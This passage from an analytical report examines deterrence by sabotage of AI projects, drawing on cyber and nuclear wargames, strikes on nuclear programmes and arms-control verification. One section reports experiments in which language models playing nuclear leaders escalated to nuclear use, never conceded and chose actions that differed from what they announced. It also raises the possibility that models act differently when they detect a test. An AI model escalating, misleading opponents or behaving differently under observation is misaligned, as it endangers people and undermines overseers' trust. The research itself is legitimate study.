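The models in the last two sections assign payoffs to governments and calculate what those governments should do. In wargames and experiments, the players make that judgement. Researchers describe a crisis, ask people to respond, and vary one detail, such as whether the players have a cyber weapon, to see whether the responses change. The results can show how people reason about threats that governments have rarely or never carried out. They are much weaker evidence of how often a government would act as the players did, because the players' lives are not at risk if the plan goes wrong.

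### A secret way to disable a rival's nuclear forces

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience.

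Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. For each scenario, the team chose from a list of sixteen actions and wrote a plan.

The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit, a secret way into the network that the neighbour used to command its nuclear weapons. Using it would probably stop the neighbour from launching them, but nobody knew for how long. Teams in the second group learned that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own network. The third group had both the exploit and this vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

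| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit did in the second. If the groups were about the same size, the 21 and 11 per cent amount to roughly six teams and three. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would have one is well under 1 per cent. But luck could easily explain the gap between six teams and three, and could also explain the difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario, about seven teams out of 115.

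No team cited the vulnerability in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained, often because they doubted that their own weapons would work. These results give little support to the view of many strategists, who had expected the vulnerability to be the dangerous part because a state that fears losing control of its weapons might use them while it can.

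The exploit also encouraged other kinds of attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and 4, none of which had received an exploit, planned strikes without it. The pattern suggests that players saw the cyberattack as a chance to launch a larger attack, and that they might lose this chance at any time.

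Players were also quite confident in cyber weapons. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their second plan, although nothing in their briefing suggested they had it. A state that threatens sabotage may therefore overestimate its own arsenal as well as its rival's.

The teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability most resemble rivals under MAIM, since each side could disable something vital to the other. In the first scenario, where the stakes were modest, their vulnerability seems to have restrained them, as they used the exploit about half as often as teams that could not be attacked the same way in return. In the second scenario, where the stakes were high, this restraint disappeared and the mutual threat gave teams a reason to attack first. Some of these teams explained that they had to assume their own network was compromised, so they attacked the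 neighbour's network to buy time. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the stakes of an AI race would be closer to those of the second scenario. However, disabling a data centre does not stop its owner from launching missiles, so an attacker would have less to gain from following up with a larger attack.

Several teams responded to the vulnerability by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team in the first scenario told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour about this policy. This might deter a cyberattack, but a technical fault mistaken for one could then start a nuclear war.

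Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so their percentages describe something like a worst case. They also kept the two states equal and gave the teams no live opponent, which made the plans easy to compare but meant that no team had to deal with the other side's response. They recommend spreading command networks over more sites and connections, so that an attacker can't be confident of disabling them. This is deterrence by denial, and it targets the overconfidence that emerged as the main danger in the game. Schneider (2026) develops the recommendation, arguing that highly centralised networks create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complicated and entangled ones make accidents more likely.

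### Cyberattacks in place of force

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano reached a more comforting conclusion in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). They collected 2,993 usable survey responses from adults in the United States, Russia and Israel, about a thousand per country. Respondents read about a territorial dispute between Green and Purple, two imaginary nuclear-armed rivals, and recommended what Green should do. The four versions of the scenario differed in whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether Green could respond with cyber operations.

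| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Lowest and highest share escalating across the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% | 8.4% to 11.0% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 14.0% to 16.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% | 4.8% to 6.0% |

Participants' nationality made far more difference than cyber incidents or cyber options, neither of which changed the share who wanted to escalate by more than about three percentage points in any country. The evidence is weaker for Jensen and Valeriano's further claim that cyber operations are an "offramp" that lets states respond without using force. Russians with cyber options chose to de-escalate 53 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

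Better evidence comes from Americans who wanted a proportional response. Without cyber options, 110 of them chose a show of military force, and with cyber options only 66 did. Russians and Israelis also chose shows of force less often when they had cyber options. But people with cyber options had a longer list to choose from, which would somewhat reduce how often they chose each of the other options.

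*How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) used wargames instead of a survey, and again varied the trigger and the available responses in a military dispute between equal powers. Players with cyber options escalated less because they used those options in place of conventional force. Players without cyber options turned to conventional escalation whether or not the crisis had begun with a cyberattack.

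These results look like the opposite of what Schneider and colleagues found, perhaps because the two groups of researchers gave players different options. Jensen and colleagues offered a range of cyber operations, many of them mild, and players used them to respond without shooting. Schneider and colleagues gave players a single exploit that could disarm a nuclear rival, and players built military campaigns around it. In the Atlantic Council survey, the few Russians who wanted to escalate in cyberspace chose an attack on nuclear command networks more often than any other cyber option, though only 24 people did so and the preference was not statistically significant.

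The effect of a cyber weapon probably depends on what it can disable. A modest operation against a data centre could well replace a missile strike, as MAIM's supporters hope. But a mild operation is also a poor threat. Jensen and Valeriano themselves describe cyber options as "weak instruments of coercion", and a government that expected only a nuisance would have little reason to give up a project that might bring it superintelligence.

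Earlier games found players more reluctant to use cyber weapons. According to the Atlantic Council's summary, Schneider's analysis of war games between 2011 and 2016 found that government officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes, because they feared nuclear escalation. In her 2023 game, 45 per cent of the teams that had only an exploit used it in the first scenario, when most teams still relied on diplomacy and sanctions. The later players may have been bolder because they had grown used to cyber operations, or because the researchers gave them an unusually good weapon.

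Reluctance also seems to depend on who is playing. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a game set in a weak and corrupt state, where players took the roles of the government, a paramilitary group, a multinational company and a network of hackers. Government players used cyberattacks against domestic opponents, and opposition groups leaked secrets as blackmail. Contests over AI may come to involve a similar mix of governments, companies and hackers, which games between two governments leave out.

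Fischerkeller, in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, objects to drawing reassurance from any of this, because no two nuclear-armed peers have used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis and the only available evidence is academic. In the Institute for Defense Analyses version of the essay, he describes the claims in Jensen and Valeriano's 2019 paper as extrapolations that their research could not test directly. This criticism is fair when applied to the survey, whose respondents gave an opinion about a crisis they had just been told about and never saw what Purple did next. It applies less to the 2024 wargames, which tested whether cyber options reduce escalation in an imaginary military dispute.

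*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that a state finding an intruder in its networks may mistake spying for preparation to attack. A player's briefing tends to remove this danger when it describes the threat in a few plain sentences. But someone who finds a foreign intruder inside an AI company would face it, because stealing a model and preparing to sabotage it can begin in the same way.

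### Whether people hit back

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used survey experiments in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) to test whether people want revenge less when the attacker used a computer. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, they found that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. The reason is unclear, since people react to cyber and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways. *Responding to Uncertainty* considers whether the covertness of an attack matters.

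If the public is less eager to avenge a cyberattack, sabotage is less likely to start a war, which makes it less risky to enforce an AI limit by sabotage. But threats to retaliate for cyberattacks are then also less credible, which makes it harder to deter a rival from sabotaging a project that complies with the limit.

The restraint has limits. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) showed Americans descriptions of cyberattacks that varied in several respects at once. Respondents favoured retaliating in kind, but were willing to go further as economic damage and casualties rose, and supported harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. If a foreign intelligence service wrecked a project worth hundreds of billions, the attack would have several of the features that raised support for a harsh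 response. The preference for retaliation in kind also gives governments a popular reason to stockpile cyber weapons.

Public opinion is at best one influence on a government in a crisis, and the decision might be secret. The attacks in these surveys also did familiar kinds of damage. People judging the sabotage of an AI project would need to decide how much the victim had lost and whether it deserved the loss. Their answer might depend a good deal on whether the project had broken an agreed limit, and these surveys included no such limit.

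### Language models with nuclear weapons

Researchers have also used AI systems as players in wargames. A language model can play hundreds of turns without fatigue affecting its play, and it writes out its reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

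Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which it saw described in words, without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

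| Model | Signalled with nuclear forces | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the games against copies of itself, so the last column represents no games for Claude, one for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents in which the program escalated choices that were already extreme, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign.

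Payne reports that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and that conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible. Across more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions among the thirty options. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

This counts against the idea that a threat mainly needs to be credible. But Payne's game may have left out something else that Schelling's threats depend on, a promise that stopping will bring safety. A model that gave ground in the game moved closer to defeat, with no guarantee that its opponent would stop there. In a contest that one side has to win, a credible threat mostly gives the other side a reason to act sooner.

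Deadlines had the largest effect. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of games with one, and its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17 per cent of games to all of them. In one game with a deadline, Claude held a large lead on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

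Schelling thought that compellence needs a deadline, and a response window in an AI race would impose one on whoever was behind. Payne's result suggests that a deadline can also push the losing side to gamble. The evidence is limited because only twelve games had a deadline, and each deadline was part of a particular scenario. As Payne acknowledges, the games cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

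In one game, GPT-5.2 looks less like a player setting a trap than like a bluffer whose real threat nobody believed, which is a familiar problem for human governments too. Payne says the model built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it to strike in the last turns. However, two turns before the strike it did what it had announced, and one turn before it did much less than it had announced. On the final turn it announced the same level of attack that it chose, and the program's accident turned that into all-out war. Its opponent had expected a conventional mobilisation.

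### The same models in a different game

A second experiment shows how much the set-up matters. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI, in which two players each choose once between two actions. GPT-5.1, one of the 15, had written the scenarios from a public catalogue of AI risks. Across all the scenarios, the models failed 39 per cent of the time to pick the action that was best for the two players combined.

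In one scenario close to AI safety agreements, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, without knowing what a rival has decided. In this prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast did not. Across all 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in only 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but in 85 per cent of stag hunts, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in prisoner's dilemmas (59 per cent) than in stag hunts (31 per cent).

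Every model faced the same payoffs, so the differences in their choices must come from how companies built and trained the models. No single model's choice shows what a rational government would do.

The game of chicken gives the clearest contrast with Payne's results. Two players head for a collision, and each would like the other to swerve. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each picked a socially best action in 91 per cent of these scenarios, usually avoiding the collision. Neither model ever made a concession in Payne's crises, which were long and had a reputation to protect and a winner at the end, whereas the chicken scenarios were short and involved one decision. A government's AI adviser may behave differently depending largely on how staff describe the problem.

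Cobben and colleagues also tested changes to the games, which improved the share of good outcomes by up to 31 per cent. Third-party mediation worked best. It is an attractive alternative to threats because it needs no weapon. However, a model's acceptance of a mediator in a paragraph of text is weak evidence that a great power would accept one.

### Where people and models disagree

Earlier research had found that language models tend to escalate. Payne cites Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found this in several models in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were heavily influenced by the wording of the scenario.

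The large gap between people and models in the newer figures could come mostly from the length of the games. About 9 per cent of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario used nuclear weapons, while Payne's models used them in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. However, a human team made one plan for each scenario, and Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average. A team with a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns would use them at least once in 78 per cent of games (1 − 0.91¹⁶ = 0.78). This calculation is rough, because real teams would not make each decision independently and most of Payne's turns were probably less desperate than an invasion. The study by Lamparth and colleagues is better evidence of a real difference, because people and models faced the same situation.

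People and models also differed in what seemed to hold them back. Many of Schneider and colleagues' players described nuclear use as a line they did not want to cross, and one player who pushed for it as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team. Payne found that the nuclear taboo did little to restrain his models. Part of this difference may arise because the people played in teams, while each model played alone with no colleagues to overrule it. Researchers could test this by assigning several models to cabinet roles or by having people play alone.

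None of the players, human or machine, had anything real to lose. That might make people more reckless, or more cautious if they want to look responsible in front of colleagues. Models may behave differently if they detect a test. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34 per cent of cases, but a model might not write this down.

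The largest gap in the human evidence is whether threatening to use a cyber weapon makes a rival stop. Schneider and colleagues' teams had no opponent who could give way, and Jensen and Valeriano's respondents never heard back from Purple, so the two studies show only what people do with a cyber weapon or after an attack. Payne's models did face an opponent that could comply, and it usually escalated. A game with people on both sides could test whether human teams would also escalate, especially if complying brought a believable promise of safety.

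## Attacks on nuclear programmes and negotiated limits

Governments have sometimes used force to keep a rival from building a dangerous technology, and attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for sabotaging an AI project. In these attacks too, the attacker has usually acted long before the target could have a weapon, and on uncertain evidence of the target's intentions.

### Who attacks, and what it achieves

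After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps began to collect such cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes their dataset, which covers every strike on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every known case in which a government seriously considered a strike but decided against it. The table lists some of the attacks that Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

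| Date | Attacker and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies, heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | First raid failed; later bombing cost a few months' production, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
| 1980 | Iran, Iraq's Osirak reactor | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel, Osirak | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq, Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant | Varying damage over several raids |
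| 1991 | United States, many Iraqi sites | Heavy damage to some; others survived, partly because the attackers did not know about them |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria's al-Kibar reactor | Heavy damage before the reactor had started |

Some planned attacks on nuclear programmes were never carried out. The United States planned an attack to stop China's first bomb in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union planned one against China in 1969, and Indira Gandhi approved an Indian raid on Pakistan but called it off at the last minute.

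Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments are much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian state's programme than a democracy's. An attack usually also requires a history of violent conflict between the two states. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a register of replications. This rules out a calculation error but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases sensibly.

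The evidence on what deters attacks is harder to interpret. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) challenge the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers, and conclude that a state will accept serious consequences if it feels threatened enough. Yet Fuhrmann writes in his own case histories that the United States spared China and North Korea partly because the consequences of attacking looked too severe, and that India feared condemnation. The dataset may hide such restraint because it groups governments that seriously considered attacking with those that attacked. Still, the finding supports one part of the case for MAIM, that a frightened state may well attack.

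Two researchers studied 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime strikes delayed programmes only modestly, and wartime strikes did less. The strikes that caused delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law gives an attacker the least justification. An enforcer of AI limits would face the same conflict, since the best time to sabotage a project is probably when the evidence against it is weakest.

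We can learn little from these cases about governments that never started a programme because they feared an attack. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and fear of attack deters 15 of them from trying. Enemies strike the other five and stop one. A count of the strikes would show four failures out of five, although threats and force together stopped 16 of the 20. The count would be the same if only five governments had ever wanted a bomb and the threat had deterred none of them. Including attacks that governments considered and rejected does not solve this problem, because a government that gave up its ambitions early enough would not appear among those cases either.

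A second kind of selection makes force look more effective than it is. Attackers prefer targets they can destroy, and both Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had concentrated their most important work at one site. A strike on a programme spread over many sites would probably achieve less.

### Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France agreed to supply a research reactor much less suited to that purpose. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still publicly called it "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. In April 1979 Israeli agents sabotaged the project by setting off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse, damaging the reactor cores. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli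 F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun to operate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

The Israelis thought the reactor could make about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, the French 4, the Iraqis 2 and the CIA about 1. If a bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, Iraq would have needed between seven and a half months and five years to make enough, assuming nobody stopped it. To produce enough for one bomb, workers would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times in a building where French technicians worked continuously, and France could have cut off the fuel. Roger Richter, a former inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was among those who thought Iraq could have cheated anyway. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and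 that the agency later accounted for all the fuel.

Iraq's response is the main evidence against the raid. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to a USC Dornsife article, the study describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter says that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but agrees that the commitment grew after the raid. Saddam brought back a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. (The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives only a tenfold increase, so the exact growth is uncertain.) The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings. Iraq also stayed in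 the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep visiting the ruined reactor while the real work went on elsewhere.

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the new route was slower. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, thought the delay was just long enough, because war and inspections then kept Saddam from finishing a bomb. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because it had not solved the problems of designing one. He also notes that by 1990 Iraq had a working centrifuge and plans for a thousand more, which its chief scientist expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994.

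The raid probably closed off one route to a bomb, but it gave Iraq a stronger motive to take another that outsiders could not see. Some of the secret programme's growth might have happened anyway, since Iraq was at war with Iran. But the delay was valuable largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait and brought on a war that wrecked the secret programme, and Israel could not have counted on either event.

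Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with very little infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack may settle any internal debate in favour of getting a bomb.

### The strikes on Iran

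Iran was in this second position when the United States bombed it in June 2025. The targets included a research centre at Isfahan and the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow. American aircraft dropped 14 of their largest bunker-busting bombs. Soon afterwards the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cited reports of significant damage but said nobody had established whether Iran had moved its nuclear material and equipment beforehand or could recover them. According to press reports, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a classified assessment that the strikes would delay an Iranian bomb by perhaps only a few months, if Iran chose to build one.

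Fuhrmann and Kreps had anticipated such a result in 2012. They noted that Iran had spread out its facilities after seeing what happened to Iraq, might have undiscovered ones, and had the experts to rebuild without much foreign help. They also judged an attack less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Iran had not fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. The later attack does not refute that judgement, which concerned the odds in 2012.

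Damage estimates from the first weeks after the strikes are a poor guide to what Iran would do afterwards. The destruction of Iraq's reactor in 1981 was plain to see, yet Iraq hid the extent of its new programme from the United States until after the Gulf War. Any claim in late 2026 that the strikes ended Iran's effort, or sped it up, should rest on inspections that account for the enriched uranium and look for undeclared sites, not just on photographs of craters.

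If the delay was only a few months, it would not meet Delaney's test for sabotage of American AI, which requires a delay of at least six months.

### Staying vulnerable by agreement

During the Cold War the superpowers also accepted limits on their weapons without being attacked. The best-known example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which they agreed to build very few defences against long-range missiles.

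Forbidding missile defence can discourage a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The 100 that survive are enough to deter the attack. If the attacker also has a defence that can stop 90 missiles, only ten get through, and striking first starts to look survivable. The same defence would hardly matter against all 1,000, so it is most useful to whoever attacks first. The other country has to build more missiles, or plan to fire them before it loses them. Leaving both sides exposed therefore helped both crisis stability and arms-race stability.

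Governments had other motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union all at once. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the search for stability does not fully explain Cold War arms control, and that both superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

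The ABM Treaty is an awkward model for the agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues want on leaving AI projects open to sabotage. The treaty made a first strike less attractive, whereas an agreement not to protect data centres would make one easier.

Later treaties had to deal with weapons that were harder to watch. START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, added data exchanges and on-site inspections to satellite surveillance. American officials, who did not expect to catch every violation, asked whether they would detect a militarily significant one early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit.

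That standard depends on speed as much as on the quality of inspection. Suppose a cheat needs 20 months to build enough hidden missiles to matter, and the other side needs six months to respond. Inspectors then have 14 months to find the missiles. If they have a 10 per cent chance of success each month, they fail 23 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁴ = 0.23). If an AI breakout took eight months and the response still took six, inspectors with the same monthly chance would have two months and would fail 81 per cent of the time. This is the same problem as Gan's shrinking response window.

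Detection also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a sharp critic of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, the response time in the calculation should include months of political hesitation. An AI agreement could reduce this hesitation by specifying the consequences of each violation in advance.

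### Why inspection can be dangerous

Arms control treaties are rare, even though arms races waste so much money and inspection may deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because monitoring can reveal too much. It has to show that a state is complying without giving its rival information it could use to attack or out-arm that state.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state will comply if

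(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the cheating side loses when the deal ends, *G* is what it gains from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *S* = 10, *G* = 50, *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, detection has to work at least a third of the time to deter cheating. If the weapon is quicker to build and *λ* is 0.2, that threshold rises to 87.5 per cent.

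Now suppose that any inspection good enough to detect more than 60 per cent of secret efforts would also show the inspecting state how to win a war. The two states can then agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. Both would be better off with a treaty on the faster weapon, but any inspection thorough enough to reassure one state would endanger the other.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and full inspections could have proved this. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. He obstructed them, American officials took this as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Assurance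 failed as much as monitoring did, because Saddam had reason to think that cooperating would make him easier to kill.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, since conscripts and civilian factories could be mobilised quickly. Britain, for one, refused the necessary inspections because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.

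Better inspection methods can sometimes let states verify an agreement without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, until they realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty allowed access to one missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

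Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over two centuries. That suggests the problem is common, but it does not prove that inspection caused each negotiation to fail. Like Gan's, their model leaves out false alarms, since inspectors can miss cheating but never accuse a state that has complied.

### Inspecting AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is about as hard to limit as a technology can be, because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and occur throughout the economy. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the host country's military. Inspectors checking an advanced AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how people use it, which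 would expose both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

One proposal would have leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Governments have created such differences before. Long-range missiles and space rockets once sat on similar launch pads, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets.

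Watermarks could make some AI-equipped weapons easier to count. They would help much less with monitoring the development of dangerous systems, which may happen in a civilian laboratory. Owners also choose whether to mark their systems, so a state planning a breakout would leave the watermark off.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of computation and let a joint body check the records. Neither would have to stop training, and each would gain warning of what the other was doing. Chips that can prove what they were used for, which Aarne and Petrie also discuss, could keep the training process itself secret, much as the factory sensor protected secrets about the other missiles. This avoids some of Vaynman and Volpe's objection because counting computation requires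 less access than judging a model's purpose.

Daley bases his caution on the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, not the result of technical calculations. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

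He argues that in AI the difficulties make each other worse. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations, but also infer secrets from the same records. If a state then restricts the records, doubts remain, and domestic opponents can use those doubts to demand more access. He also concedes that a state expecting a lasting advantage from being first has no reason to give warning, so the bargain suits rivals who think any lead will be temporary.

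Large data centres are at least as visible as reactors, which makes both inspection and attack easier, but the activity inside them is much harder to observe. Making plutonium at Osirak would have required moving a great many rods, whereas a forbidden training run may look from outside like a permitted one. Civilian use did not protect Osirak, which was officially a research reactor under international safeguards, or Bushehr, which was meant to generate electricity. Civilian use might protect data centres somewhat better if an attacker worries about disabling services that its own citizens or allies use.

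An AI programme could also be easier to rebuild than a nuclear one. A developer can keep copies of a trained model in many places, and its researchers remember what they learned, as Iraq's did. A strike on one site would then destroy computing power and delay work without removing the capability. A state that cannot make its own advanced chips might struggle to replace them, as Iraq did when France declined to replace its reactor. Even a short delay might matter, because a few months mean more in a fast AI race than in a nuclear programme that takes a decade.

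The largest difference is that the United States and China would each be considering an attack on a country that could destroy its cities. The states that suffered peacetime strikes had no nuclear weapons, and their attackers could expect to survive any retaliation. Fuhrmann's one example of an actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities is from the 1991 war, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a long way. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, but did not.

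## Threats, restraint and build-up in cyber conflict between states

Nuclear-armed states have mostly avoided attacking each other's weapons programmes, but they often break into each other's computers. Researchers therefore have hundreds of cases in which to study whether threats prevent cyberattacks, whether cyberattacks lead to more serious conflict, and whether states respond to offence in kind. The cases suggest that states are fairly restrained in the damage they do to each other through cyberattacks, but much less so in building the means to do more.

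### Counting attacks and answers

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen collect publicly known cyber operations between rival states in the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. One entry can cover a campaign of thousands of break-ins. They class each operation as espionage, disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic) or degradation (damaging or destroying part of a network). They score its severity from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (mass death).

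A Cato Institute paper by the dataset's compilers covers 272 cyber operations between 2000 and 2016. The victim responded to 89 of them, or 33 per cent, with its own cyber operation within a year. Of these responses, 54 were mild, such as defacing a website, and 25 of the other 35 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Responses were usually no more severe than the original operation.

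Some of the 89 may not have been retaliation. If a state launches operations against its rival at random, on average once every two and a half years, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will fall in the year after any given attack (1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.33). But the count also leaves out responses that nobody made public and responses by other means, such as sanctions and indictments.

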